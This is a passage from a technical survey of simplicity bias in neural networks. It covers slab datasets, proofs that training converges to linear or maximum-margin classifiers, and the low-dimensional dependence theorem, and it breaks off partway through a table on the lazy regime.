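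Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, help only if the members make different mistakes. On data with only 5-slab coordinates, networks with different random starts learned different slabs. With a small training set, single networks reached about 75% test accuracy, and ensembles of ten scored about 20 percentage points higher. Shah and colleagues then tested a noisy LMS-7 in which the linear coordinate was ambiguous for half of the examples, so the best threshold on that coordinate classified 75% of examples correctly. Every network learned that threshold and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten were also right on 75%.

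*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method meant to make the members differ. It trains networks one after another and keeps each from reusing the main weight directions of its predecessors. On images that join a digit to a photograph, the later networks began to use the photograph. In larger image models, however, the method produced no more diversity than training from new random initializations.

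Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst perturbation of it within a distance ε, which directly favors a large input margin. Shah and colleagues applied it to 20-dimensional data with ten 5-slabs, with gaps of 0.1, and ten 7-slabs, with gaps of 0.3. A rule using every coordinate can reach an input margin of about 0.62, and one using only the 5-slabs can reach about 0.30. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units reached full robust accuracy for ε up to 0.25, using only the 5-slabs. At ε of 0.3 and above, where a robust rule also needs the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. Doubling the width did not help. The data had no linear coordinate, so the experiment shows that adversarial training failed to overcome a bias toward 5-slabs over 7-slabs.

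### Objections to the constructed data

Any learning bias will hurt on some dataset, so a reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper objected that constructing a dataset where simplicity bias hurts proves little unless it resembles real problems. Shah and colleagues defended the dataset's realism, but the reviewer did not find their argument decisive. Shah and colleagues had also reported the same preference on the joined images, where the features are easier to recognize but harder to define. Morwani and colleagues attribute the field's reliance on constructed datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature.

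The independence of the slabs may also matter. For any one slab, the other 48 act much like the Gaussian noise in the theorem. If the 49 slabs were identical copies, they would be equivalent to a single slab stretched sevenfold, with a gap of 1.4 compared with 0.2 for the linear cue. A network might well learn that slab. Natural features are often correlated rather than independent.

Shah and colleagues kept k at 5 or 7 because SGD learns such slabs quickly. Gradient methods are known to fail on similar functions with many alternations, so with a large k, a network might ignore the slabs simply because it cannot learn them. The runs on LMS-5 ended once the training loss fell below 0.01, so they do not show what much longer training would do. The grid search on the noisy data covered only SGD with standard settings, and the researchers say it does not prove that SGD or its variants cannot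 overcome the bias.

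## The 2021 proof of convergence to a linear classifier on symmetric data

The results of Shah and colleagues don't show whether a network that has learned the linear cue would also learn a nonlinear one if trained much longer. Lyu and colleagues proved that it would not on symmetric data, where every example x is paired with an example −x that has the opposite label. If a two-layer leaky ReLU network without biases starts from small enough weights and trains indefinitely on linearly separable symmetric data, it converges to a linear classifier. But any such network that fits symmetric data already contains a correct linear rule, so the theorem provides less evidence about ignored cues than it might seem to.

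### The largest normalized margin is linear

The network is f(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ(wₖ·x), with m leaky ReLU units and no biases. Gradient flow trains both layers on the logistic loss. The n inputs have length at most 1, and a linear rule separates the classes.

Earlier theorems show that once such a network's loss falls below (ln 2)/n, the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without bound, and their direction converges to a stationary point of the normalized-margin problem. A stationary point need not maximize the normalized margin, though. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) are labeled positive and their negatives are labeled negative. The ReLU network ½φ(x₁ + x₂) + ½φ(x₁ − x₂) − φ(−x₁) outputs exactly ±1 on all six points and is stationary, but its decision boundary is the bent line x₁ = −|x₂|/3. Its normalized margin is about 0.21, compared with 0.25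 for a network that computes x₁. Lyu and colleagues also construct similar examples for leaky ReLU.

Suppose the data are separable and symmetric, and let w\* be the unit vector of the maximum-margin linear separator. By Theorem 4.2, every network with at least two units that attains the largest normalized margin computes ((1 + α)/4) w\*·x when its parameters are scaled to norm 1.

The proof replaces any network f with a two-unit network that computes ½(f(x) − f(−x)). This function is linear because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. If f classifies both x and −x correctly with a margin of at least γ, so does the new function. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new network's parameter norm is no larger, so its normalized margin is at least as large. If the original network was already optimal, both inequalities must be equalities. Its hidden weight vectors then all lie on one line, and the units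 pointing in opposite directions along that line balance, so the original network is also linear. The weight vector of the best linear function points along w\*.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 4.3 states that gradient flow reaches this maximum. The initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian with scale σ. With probability 1 − 2^−(m−1) over their directions and relative sizes, where m is the number of hidden units, there is a threshold for σ below which the network converges in direction to the maximum-margin linear classifier. This probability is 50% for two units and 99.8% for ten.

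The theorem gives no value for the threshold, which depends on the data and on the random draw. It also has two technical conditions: no data point may be perpendicular to the mean vector μ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and gradient flow must have a unique path from certain starting points. Uniqueness can fail because the leaky ReLU has a kink at zero.

### Early training aligns every unit with the mean

While the weights are tiny, every output is close to 0, and the logistic loss on an example is approximately ln 2 − ½yᵢf(xᵢ). The average loss is then

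L(θ) ≈ ln 2 − Σₖ aₖ G(wₖ), where G(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(w·xᵢ).

The function G measures how strongly the output of a single unit with weights w correlates with the label. No term in the sum involves more than one unit, so each unit initially moves as if it were alone:

dw/dt ≈ a ∇G(w), da/dt ≈ G(w).

On general data, G can have several peaks, and different units may head for different ones. Symmetry removes this possibility. The points x and −x together contribute φ(w·x) − φ(−w·x) = (1 + α)w·x, so G is the linear function ((1 + α)/4) μ·w. (Lyu and colleagues print twice this factor, which affects only the time scale.)

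With μ̄ as the unit vector along μ and λ = (1 + α)‖μ‖/4, the equations become dw/dt = λaμ̄ and da/dt = λμ̄·w. The sum μ̄·w + a grows like e^(λt), the difference μ̄·w − a shrinks like e^(−λt), and the part of w perpendicular to μ does not change. Lyu and colleagues compare this to power iteration, in which repeatedly multiplying by a matrix turns almost any vector toward the matrix's leading eigenvector.

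If a unit's sum μ̄·w + a is initially positive, the unit turns toward μ and its output weight becomes positive. If the sum is negative, the unit turns toward −μ and its output weight becomes negative. The two outcomes are equally likely, so all m units turn the same way with probability 2 × 2^−m. This is the theorem's failure probability, because the proof requires at least one unit of each sign.

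### From two units to the maximum-margin separator

Once the units have aligned, those with positive output weights point in nearly the same direction as one another, and so do those with negative output weights. Within each group, the units respond to the data in the same proportions and receive nearly parallel gradients, so the group acts like a single unit. Lyu and colleagues prove that, as σ goes to zero, the m-unit network follows the path of a two-unit network more and more closely over any fixed stretch of time.

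They then show that the two-unit network converges in direction to (w\*, −w\*, 1, −1), where the first two entries are the hidden weight vectors and the last two are the output weights. A network with these weights computes the linear rule of Theorem 4.2.

The comparison holds for a fixed training time as the initial weights shrink, but the theorem concerns fixed initial weights and unlimited training time. To close this gap, Lyu and colleagues prove that if a network's weights are large enough and their direction is close enough to a local maximum of the normalized margin, the network converges to a nearby direction with the same normalized margin as that maximum. With a small enough initialization, the m-unit network meets both conditions during training. Its limit therefore has the maximum normalized margin, so by Theorem 4.2 it is linear.

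### A worked example

In one example, the positive points are (2, 3) and (2, −1), and the negative points are (−2, −3) and (−2, 1). Dividing all coordinates by 4 makes every input's length less than 1 without changing its direction. The mean vector μ points along (2, 1), about 27° from the first coordinate axis. The maximum-margin separator is w\* = (1, 0), because the point closest to the origin on the line between the two positive points is (2, 0). The example also satisfies the theorem's technical conditions.

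With α = ½ and the rescaled inputs, the growth rate λ is about 0.21, so weights of size 10⁻⁶ reach 10⁻² after about 44 units of time. Their component perpendicular to μ stays near 10⁻⁶, so by then the units lie almost exactly along ±(2, 1). The sign of 2x₁ + x₂ already classifies all four points correctly. In the original coordinates, its boundary is 1.34 from the nearest points, compared with 2 for the boundary x₁ = 0.

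The second phase is easiest to follow when the positive and negative units are equally large, because the network then computes a linear function v·x throughout. While v points along (2, 1), the output on (2, 3) is 7/3 times the output on (2, −1). As the outputs grow, the gradient of the logistic loss therefore shrinks faster on (2, 3), so (2, −1) supplies more and more of the update and v turns toward the first axis. The direction settles when (2, −1) and its negative have three times the weight of the other pair in the update, because (2, 3) + 3(2, −1) = (8, 0), which lies on that axis.

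An influence ratio of 3 means that the outputs on the two positive points differ by ln 3. In the rescaled coordinates this difference equals v₂, so v₂ approaches about 1.1 while v₁ grows without bound. The angle between v and the v₁ axis shrinks very slowly. By the time it is below 1°, every output exceeds 30 in magnitude and the loss is below 10⁻¹³. An ordinary training run would end long before that and still give x₂ some weight.

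The second coordinate in this example, x₂, predicts the label perfectly on its own. Its values −3, −1, 1 and 3 belong to the negative, positive, negative and positive class respectively, which makes it a 4-slab. The trained network ignores x₂, but a two-layer network without biases could not have used the slab rule anyway.

### Why symmetry leaves no nonlinear alternative

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, explain this limitation with a short identity. The leaky ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an absolute value:

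φ(z) = ((1 + α)/2) z + ((1 − α)/2) |z|.

Summing over the hidden units gives f(x) = h(x) + g(x), where h is linear and g is even, meaning that g(−x) = g(x). So if the network computes an odd function, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), that function must be linear. The same holds for plain ReLU units, where α = 0.

If a network classifies every point in a symmetric dataset correctly, then yf(x) > 0 and −yf(−x) > 0 for each point x with label y. Adding these inequalities cancels the even part of f and leaves 2yh(x) > 0, where h is the linear part. The linear part alone therefore classifies every point correctly, however the network was trained. The even part may still bend the boundary between the data points, as in the stationary network above.

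The same argument applies to the input margin. If the network classifies every point correctly even after any shift shorter than r, so does its linear part. Thus no two-layer network without biases has a larger input margin on symmetric data than the maximum-margin linear separator. In the worked example, a bent boundary could be 2.24 from every point instead of 2, but producing one would require biases or more layers. The network in Theorem 4.3 therefore could not have had a larger margin of either kind by being nonlinear.

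Symmetry also excludes the nonlinear cues in the work described so far. If a coordinate fully predicts the label and the data are symmetric, its highest and lowest intervals mirror each other and must belong to opposite classes. The number of intervals must then be even, which rules out 3-slabs, 5-slabs and 7-slabs. XOR is ruled out because it gives x and −x the same label, whereas symmetric data require opposite labels. Slabs with an even number of intervals, such as the one in the worked example, are possible, but the rule they require is an odd nonlinear function, which the network cannot compute. So although the theorem proves convergence to a linear rule, it does not show that gradient training neglects a nonlinear cue the network could have used.

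Zhang and colleagues show that, on symmetric data, a two-layer network without biases trains like a linear network, but at (1 + α)/2 times the speed. A ReLU network therefore takes exactly twice as long as its linear counterpart. They conclude that the result of Lyu and colleagues follows from what was already known about linear networks. The equivalence requires hidden weights that start out exactly aligned, with equally large positive and negative groups, whereas Lyu and colleagues derive the alignment from random weights. Still, Zhang and colleagues' formula for the weights was accurate to within 0.3% in simulations that started from small random weights. Hajjar and Chizat (2022), in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, had similarly concluded that training an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases reduces to training a linear predictor when the target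 function is odd.

Making data symmetric is therefore risky. Lyu and colleagues note that someone who knows the true rule is linear can do so by adding (−x, −y) for every example (x, y). Zhang and colleagues warn that if the true rule is not linear, the added examples can prevent the network from learning a task it might otherwise have learned.

Biases remove the restriction, because a bias acts like an additional input coordinate with a constant value, and a constant does not change sign when x does. Theorem 4.3 then no longer applies, although networks with biases may still behave much like linear ones. Lyu and colleagues trained a network with 100 units and biases on 10 to 100 Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, labelled by a linear rule. They compared it with a support vector machine, which finds the maximum-margin linear classifier directly. The test errors never differed by more than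 two percentage points, but the network's error was lower for eight of the ten dataset sizes. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in which adding biases made the training of ReLU networks resemble that of linear models more closely. Neither set of experiments included a fully predictive nonlinear cue alongside the linear one.

### Three added points separate linearity from margin

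On symmetric data the linear rule also has the largest normalized margin, so the result cannot show whether gradient flow favours linear rules or large margins. Theorem 6.2 separates the two. Lyu and colleagues start with any linearly separable dataset and its maximum-margin separator w\*. They choose a unit vector u perpendicular to w\* and add three positive points:

- Hw\*, far out along w\*
- εw\* + Ku, close to the boundary and far to one side
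- εw\* − Ku, close to the boundary and far to the other side

When H and K are large enough and ε is small enough, gradient flow from small initial weights converges in direction to a network that computes ½φ(w\*·x). The network's output has different slopes on the two sides of the boundary w\*·x = 0, but the boundary is linear and only ε away from two of the added points. A network with a bent boundary has a larger normalized margin, because units that point along u and −u can give those two points outputs proportional to K instead of ε.

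The far point Hw\* dominates the mean, so early training aligns all units with w\* or −w\*. Units with positive output weights respond to positive points with slope 1 and to negative points with the smaller slope α, and units with negative output weights do the reverse. So the large positive point now makes the positive group grow at a faster exponential rate than the negative group. If the initial weights are small enough, the negative group is negligible by the time the network's outputs are large enough to affect training.

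The remaining network acts like a single leaky ReLU unit, and training finds its best direction, w\*. To use the direction u, the network would need units that are active on only one of the two side points. Early alignment leaves no such units, and later training does not create them. The theorem assumes a uniqueness condition on gradient flow and that the size of each output weight initially equals the length of its hidden weight vector. It holds with probability at least 1 − 2^−m, failing only if no unit starts with a positive output weight.

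Theorem 6.2 does not require u to predict the labels of the original points. Lyu and colleagues describe another dataset, based on the one by Shah and colleagues, that has both a linear cue x₁ and a fully predictive 3-slab cue x₂. A third coordinate with a small constant value c provides the bias.

The linear classifier that the network converges to can have less than half the normalized margin of a nonlinear one. Let α = ½ and c = 0.05, with positive points at (0.1, ±1) and (10, ±1) and one negative point at (−1, 0). After rescaling, these points satisfy the data conditions of the general theorem behind Theorem 6.2. If gradient flow is unique where the theorem requires it, the boundary converges to x₁ = −0.025, which does not depend on x₂ and is only 0.125 from the points (0.1, ±1). The normalized margin, measured before rescaling, is 0.056, compared with 0.126 for the network φ(0.6x₁ +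 x₂) + φ(0.6x₁ − x₂), which also uses the slab.

In this example, the network doesn't learn to use the available nonlinear cue under gradient flow, even with unlimited training. But the linear cue has a large advantage because two of the five points lie at x₁ = 10. The average of yx₁ is therefore 4.2, while |x₂| never exceeds 1. Without such points, early training might not align all the units with x₁. Lyu and colleagues also ran gradient descent from very small weights on a symmetric dataset, a slab dataset and one with three added points, and all three networks converged to linear boundaries.

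### Orthogonal and nearly orthogonal data

Other theorems establish linear or nearly linear rules without assuming symmetric data, but they restrict the data or the training path in other ways. The main ones are in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021), *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers* (Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021), and *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022).

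| Work | Units | Trained layers | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaky ReLU | Both | Separable, symmetric data | Linear function with the largest normalized margin |
| Phuong and Lampert | ReLU | Both | Orthogonally separable data | Two kinds of unit, one for each class |
| Sarussi and colleagues | Leaky ReLU | Hidden only | Units with the same output sign eventually agree on every training point | Linear boundary |
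| Frei and colleagues | Leaky ReLU | Hidden only | Nearly orthogonal inputs | Linear boundary with an approximately maximal margin |

Data are orthogonally separable if any two examples of the same class have a positive inner product and any two of opposite classes have an inner product of zero or less. Every example can then serve as the weight vector of a correct linear classifier. Phuong and Lampert need this stronger condition because a ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it and can easily get stuck in a poor direction. Under their condition, G has one peak and one trough on the unit sphere. Each unit ends up active on exactly one class and stays that way, except for units that become inactive on all the data. The network then splits into two independent linear networks, one for each class.

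The final function is uφ(w₊·x) − zφ(w₋·x), where w₊ and w₋ are the maximum-margin directions for the positive and negative examples, and u and z are constants. Its decision boundary need not be straight. Phuong and Lampert tested the prediction on 500 examples in 20 dimensions. After training, the hidden weights of a 100-unit network lay almost exactly in two dimensions, and most units had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction.

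Lyu and colleagues later found that the data condition alone determines the final function. On orthogonally separable data, all stationary points of the normalized-margin problem that use units of both signs compute the same function. This result applies to some slab data. In LSN without its noise coordinates, with x₁ = γy as before, the smallest inner product between positive examples is γ² − 1, so the data are orthogonally separable when γ is above 1. Biases add 1 to every inner product (*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, 2025), and the condition still holds.

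For γ above 1, a ReLU network of any width, with or without biases, therefore converges to the boundary x₁ = 0 once its loss falls below (ln 2)/n. The initial weights don't have to be small, and the slab rule is available to the network throughout. With biases, ignoring the slab reduces the input margin by at most 11%, from √(γ² + ¼) to γ. Without biases, extending the result to s independent slab coordinates would require γ² to exceed s, and Gaussian noise coordinates usually violate the condition too.

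Sarussi and colleagues replace this assumption about the data with one about training. They assume that, from some point in training on, all units with the same output sign have positive inputs on the same training points and negative inputs on the rest. The units in each group then converge to a single direction, and a network made of two such groups of leaky ReLU units always has a linear boundary. This last step fails for plain ReLU. In their experiments, networks with small initial weights formed two tight clusters of units, while networks with large initial weights did not and learned nonlinear boundaries.

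On slab data, though, assuming agreement comes close to assuming the conclusion. A network that learns a slab needs some units that respond mainly to one side and others that respond mainly to the other, and these units disagree about the training points. Sarussi and colleagues do not prove that training leads to agreement, whereas Lyu and colleagues derive the alignment from the initial weights.

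Frei and colleagues consider inputs whose inner products with one another are small compared with their squared lengths. For Gaussian inputs, this requires the dimension d to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples n. Every stationary point of the normalized margin, defined with the output weights fixed, is then a global maximum and has a linear boundary. That boundary need not have the largest input margin, but with α = ½ and equally many positive and negative units, its input margin is at least three quarters of the largest margin of any linear classifier.

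In this setting, a network can learn a linear boundary without relying on the linear cue. All training examples have comparable influence on the learned weights, so on data with x₁ = y and unit-variance noise, x₁ contributes less to a new output than the noise typically does, by a factor of about √(d/n). With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, this factor is 10, and the network would classify only about 54% of new examples correctly. The theorem requires even more dimensions. Shah and colleagues' proof covers the opposite case, with more than d² examples, where the noise averages out and the network learns x₁.

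## The 2023 theorem that the network depends on one input direction

Lyu and colleagues proved that training converges to a linear rule on symmetric data, where a network without biases has no correct nonlinear rule to learn. Morwani and colleagues studied networks with biases, on data with any number of slab coordinates that the network could learn instead of the linear one. They proved that the network with the largest normalized margin depends only on the linear coordinate if the linear gap is wide enough. To conclude that training leads to this network, they assume infinite width and convergence.

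### Low-dimensional dependence

Shah and colleagues knew the features of their synthetic data because they had constructed them. Morwani and colleagues wanted a definition that also works when nobody can list the features, so they count the input directions that determine a model's predictions. Let P project the d-dimensional inputs onto a subspace of dimension k, and let P⊥ project them onto the perpendicular directions. A model f has low-dimensional dependence if three conditions hold for some P and some small ε₁ and ε₂:

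- k is much smaller than d.
- For two random examples x and x′, the model gives the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ the same label as x with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- A separate model trained only on P⊥x has an accuracy within ε₂ of f's.

The second condition applies the randomization test to directions instead of coordinates. The third excludes the harmless case in which the neglected directions contain nothing useful.

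The February 2023 preprint by Morwani and colleagues had a stricter second condition that required the output on the mixed input to be approximately equal to f(x). The NeurIPS version compares only the predicted labels. For example, the function f(x) = 2x₁ + |x₂| − 1/2 uses x₂, although the sign of its output always matches the sign of x₁. If the inputs also include many noise coordinates, this function meets the NeurIPS definition with k = 1 and ε₁ = 0. It fails the preprint's definition because changing x₂ can change its output substantially.

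### The independent features model

The theorem concerns data whose coordinates are independent of one another once the label is known:

p(x, y) = r(y) ∏ᵢ qᵢ(xᵢ | y),

where r is the distribution of the label and qᵢ is the distribution of coordinate i within a class. Naive Bayes classifiers rest on the same assumption. Morwani and colleagues add three conditions on the values that each class can take:

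- On x₁, the positive class starts at γ and extends upward, and the negative class starts at −γ and extends downward.
- On every other coordinate, the negative class includes the value 0 and the positive class includes both −1 and +1.
- On at least one of these other coordinates, the two classes have no values in common.

The first condition makes x₁ a linear cue with a gap of 2γ and no exceptions, so the theorem does not cover the noisy linear coordinate of the 2020 experiments. The second condition ensures that no other coordinate is a linear cue and sets the scale against which γ is measured. Noise coordinates can satisfy it, for example by ranging from −2 to 2 in both classes. The third condition guarantees that a nonlinear rule could classify every example without x₁. The results also hold after any rotation of the data.

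### The theorem

Morwani and colleagues draw each hidden unit's weights and bias uniformly from the unit sphere, set its output weight to +1 or −1 at random, and divide the network's output by the number of units. This puts training in the rich regime. As the width grows to infinity, the network becomes a probability distribution over hidden units. Its output is the average of aφ(w·x + b) over that distribution, where w is a unit's weight vector, b its bias, a its output weight and φ the ReLU. The normalized margin is defined as in the work of Lyu and colleagues, except that the norm now includes the biases, and the parameters (w, b, a) of every unit have length 1.

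Theorem 4.1 states that if γ is at least 1, exactly one distribution has the largest normalized margin. It contains two types of hidden unit in equal shares:

| Type of unit | Weight on x₁ | Weight on all other coordinates | Bias | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | γ/√(2(1 + γ²)) | 0 | 1/√(2(1 + γ²)) | 1/√2 |
| Negative | −γ/√(2(1 + γ²)) | 0 | 1/√(2(1 + γ²)) | −1/√2 |

The network therefore computes

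f(x) = [φ(1 + γx₁) − φ(1 − γx₁)] / (4√(1 + γ²)).

The network's decision boundary is x₁ = 0, and changing the other coordinates does not change its output. It therefore meets both the NeurIPS condition and the preprint's stricter one, with k = 1 and ε₁ = 0. Morwani and colleagues also set ε₂ to 0, because the remaining coordinates can classify the data perfectly. Strictly, ε₂ = 0 also requires the second model to learn to classify the data perfectly from those coordinates, as the networks of Shah and colleagues did when the linear coordinate was absent.

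For a single slab, the earlier result on orthogonally separable data already implies a linear boundary for networks of any width when γ is above 1. But with s independent slabs and biases, that result requires γ² to exceed s − 1, so 49 slabs would need γ above 6.9. Theorem 4.1 requires only γ ≥ 1 for any number of slabs.

### Why training would lead there

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) links training to the largest normalized margin. Chizat and Bach treat training as gradient flow on the distribution of hidden units. They prove that if this flow converges in a suitable sense, its limit has the largest normalized margin of any such distribution. This result is stronger than the stationary point guaranteed at finite width, because the initial units of an infinitely wide network point in every direction, including the best ones.

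Morwani and colleagues restate the conditions in an appendix. The inputs must have bounded density and lie in a bounded region. The distribution of the units' directions, the relative influence of the examples on the gradient, and the gradient itself must all converge, and the gradient's limit must satisfy a technical smoothness condition. Morwani and colleagues do not prove that training on their data meets the convergence conditions, and the result gives no rate of convergence, so a network could be far from the limit when an ordinary training run ends.

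In their preprint, Morwani and colleagues stated Theorem 4.1 as a result about the convergence of gradient flow. In the NeurIPS version, the theorem establishes only which network has the largest normalized margin, and a remark after it adds that training reaches this network if it converges. The NeurIPS abstract also explicitly limits the claim to infinite width.

LSN, the dataset of the 2020 theorem, has γ = 1 but does not meet the density condition, because x₁ and x₂ take only a few exact values. This affects only the convergence result. The largest normalized margin depends on which inputs can occur, not how often they occur, so the first part of the theorem still covers LSN if the noise is bounded.

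The theorem also assumes training on the full data distribution instead of a finite sample, so the network cannot memorize individual examples the way the 2020 networks did on the noisy data.

### The proof

The proof finds an upper limit on the normalized margin of every network and shows that the two-type network reaches it. If the data points are given any weights that add up to 1, the smallest value of y f(x) cannot exceed its weighted average. Since f is an average over hidden units, this weighted average cannot exceed the value for the best single unit, which is the upper limit.

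Morwani and colleagues put half of the weight on the negative point (−γ, 0, …, 0) and divide the other half equally among the 2^(d−1) positive points (γ, ±1, …, ±1). (The formula in their appendix has the two weights swapped.) Independence within each class guarantees that every combination of signs can occur in the positive class.

Doubling a unit's hidden weights and bias while halving its output weight does not change its contribution to the output. For a unit of length 1, the contribution is largest when a² = ‖w‖² + b² = ½, so consider a unit with a = 1/√2. On a positive point, the unit's input is α + X, where α = γw₁ + b comes from the linear coordinate and the bias, and X is the sum of the other weights with random signs. Writing E for the average over these signs, the value of the unit is

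(1/(2√2)) · [E φ(α + X) − φ(b − γw₁)].

The second term is the unit's response to the negative point, which counts against it.

Let v be the length of the unit's weight vector on the other coordinates. X has mean 0 and variance v². Morwani and colleagues bound the first term with Chebyshev's inequality, but there is a shorter argument. Since φ(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and the average of |α + X| is at most √(α² + v²),

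E φ(α + X) ≤ ½(α + √(α² + v²)).

The norm of the unit's weights is limited, so α is at most √(1 + γ²) · √(½ − v²). After substitution, the bound is largest at v = 0, and any weight on the slabs lowers it. At v = 0 it equals √((1 + γ²)/2), which the unit attains when w₁ and b are in the ratio γ to 1. The normalized margin is therefore at most √(1 + γ²)/4.

Slab weights do so little because they raise the unit's input on some positive points and lower it equally on others. These effects cancel as long as the unit is active on all of these points. The unit gains only when the ReLU sets some of the lowered inputs to zero, and this gain is smaller than the loss from having less weight on x₁ and the bias.

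The condition γ ≥ 1 removes the second term. With w₁ and b in the ratio γ to 1, the unit's input on the negative point has the same sign as 1 − γ². When γ ≥ 1, this input is zero or negative, so the unit is inactive there and on every other negative example, since the others are even farther away. The same argument applies to units with negative output weights, with the classes reversed, so the best ones are inactive on every positive example.

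Finally, suppose a share λ of the units is positive and the rest are negative. The smallest value of y f(x) is then √(1 + γ²)/2 times the smaller of λ and 1 − λ. This is largest when λ = 1/2, where it equals √(1 + γ²)/4 and matches the upper limit.

The argument uses independence to give X variance v². A weighting of positive points under which the signs average to zero and are uncorrelated is enough for this, so the data need not include all 2^(d−1) sign combinations. With identical copies of one slab, the signs always agree, and m copies are equivalent to a single slab stretched by a factor of √m. A unit that is active on only one side of the stretched slab beats the unit that reads x₁ alone once m exceeds 3(1 + γ²). At γ = 1, seven identical slabs are enough to make the maximum-margin network use them, whereas any number of independent slabs leaves the network unchanged.

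### The linear cue wins one margin and loses the other

At γ = 1, the two-type network has a normalized margin of √2/4, or 0.354. The best bias-free network on the three slab points, φ(x₁) − φ(−x₁), has a normalized margin of 0.25. Biases help because they raise a unit's input on its own class while leaving the unit inactive on the other.

A network that uses only the slab coordinate can combine the units φ(x₂) and φ(−x₂) with a negative constant. If 40% of its units are φ(x₂), 40% are φ(−x₂), and 20% supply the constant, the network computes 0.2|x₂| − 0.1. Its output is 0.1 on positive examples and −0.1 on negative ones, so its normalized margin is 0.1. No slab-only network has a larger margin, however many independent slabs it uses. This follows from the upper-limit argument with 40% of the weight on the positive points and 60% on the negative one.

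The table compares three rules at γ = 1 on data with slab values of exactly 0 and ±1. The second rule averages |xᵢ| over the slabs and compares the result with 1/2. The third rule, 2x₁ + Σᵢ(|xᵢ| − ½) with the sum taken over the slabs, has the largest possible input margin. Its normalized margin in the table is for a network that builds each term directly from ReLU units.

| Rule | Normalized margin, 1 slab | Input margin, 1 slab | Normalized margin, 49 slabs | Input margin, 49 slabs |
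|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cue only | 0.354 | 1 | 0.354 | 1 |
| Average over the slabs | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 3.5 |
| All coordinates | 0.192 | 1.12 | 0.105 | 3.64 |

With 49 slabs, the linear rule's input margin is less than a third of the largest, but its normalized margin is more than three times those of the other two rules. Adding slabs increases the input margin but not the normalized margin, because each slab needs its own hidden weights.

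This result resolves an apparent conflict with the 2020 work. Shah and colleagues cited Chizat and Bach's theorem as evidence that wide networks converge to maximum-margin classifiers, and contrasted it with their own finding of "small-margin and feature-impoverished classifiers". In 2023, Morwani and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2020 paper, derived the bias toward feature-impoverished classifiers from the same theorem. The network maximizes the normalized margin, which can be largest even when the network uses none of the slabs.

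The normalized margin also helps explain why the number of linear pieces matters. Suppose a network reads only one k-slab coordinate, with gaps of width Δ between the classes, and its outputs are all at least m in size. The output must change by at least 2m across each gap, so its slope there must reach at least 2m/Δ in size. The slope changes sign k − 2 times, and the hidden weights must be large enough to change it by at least 4m/Δ each time. The normalized margin is therefore at most Δ/(8(k − 2)), a bound that shrinks as the number of intervals grows.

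On LMS-5, the 2020 dataset with 49 five-slabs, the gap Δ is 0.2 on every coordinate. A network that uses only the linear coordinate still reaches a normalized margin of 0.050, six times the maximum of 0.0083 for a network that uses only one slab coordinate. Theorem 4.1 does not apply to this dataset, because γ would be at most about 0.31 after rescaling the inputs to put slab points at ±1. The margin comparison also leaves out networks that combine several coordinates, so it does not prove that the linear rule is optimal on LMS-5.

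### Smaller linear gaps

Theorem 4.1 does not support Shah and colleagues' claim that the bias persists when the linear gap is much smaller than the slab gap. The theorem assumes γ ≥ 1, which makes the linear gap at least twice the slab gap of 1. But this assumption is stricter than necessary for data with a single slab.

When γ is below 1, a positive unit with w₁ and b in the ratio γ to 1 is also active on the nearest negative examples, which reduces the margin. The best remedy is to lower the bias to γw₁, which makes the unit just inactive on those examples. With this bias, the linear cue alone gives a normalized margin of at most γ/(2√(1 + γ²)). The table compares this margin with the slab-only value and lists the upper limit that the same argument gives for all networks on these data.

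| γ | Linear gap / slab gap | Linear cue only | Slab only | Maximum-margin network uses the slab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.354 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.224 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.1 | Yes |

The change occurs at γ = 1/√11, or about 0.30, where the linear gap is 60% of the slab gap. At γ = 0.25, the linear cue alone still has a larger normalized margin than the slab alone, but a network that combines them has a larger one than either. So in the limit of long training, the 2020 claim holds when the linear gap is moderately smaller than the slab gap, but not when it is much smaller.

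This threshold does not depend on the dimension d, unlike the threshold for early training, which is roughly γ = 1/√log d. At d = 100 and γ = 0.4, a network might therefore start to learn the slab early in training, even though the maximum-margin network ignores it. For γ slightly below 0.30 and d far above 60,000, the slab would become useful only late in training. The two thresholds come from calculations with different losses and different treatments of biases, so these cases are only suggestive.

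### The lazy regime

For the lazy regime, Morwani and colleagues prove a weaker result about one family of datasets. The linear coordinate is x₁ = γy, and each of the other d − 1 coordinates is 0 on negative examples and +1 or −1 at random on positive examples. There are no noise coordinates. Theorem 4.2 requires γ to lie between 7 and δ√d, where δ is a small constant, and d to exceed a threshold that depends on δ. The theorem gives no value for δ or the threshold. If δ were 0.1, d would have to exceed 4,900 for any γ to qualify.

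In this regime, training moves a wide network toward the maximum-margin classifier for the neural tangent kernel. That classifier is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centered on each data point. Morwani and colleagues show that every data point has a nonzero coefficient. By symmetry, all positive points have the same coefficient, so there are only two coefficients to find, one for each class.

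Theorem 4.2 states that the classifier gives the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ the same label as x, where P projects onto x₁. It makes no such claim about the output. The formulas in the proof show that the output does change, and by a large amount. For γ = 7 and very large d, the outputs are approximately:

| | Slabs from a positive example | Slabs from a negative example |
|---|---|---|
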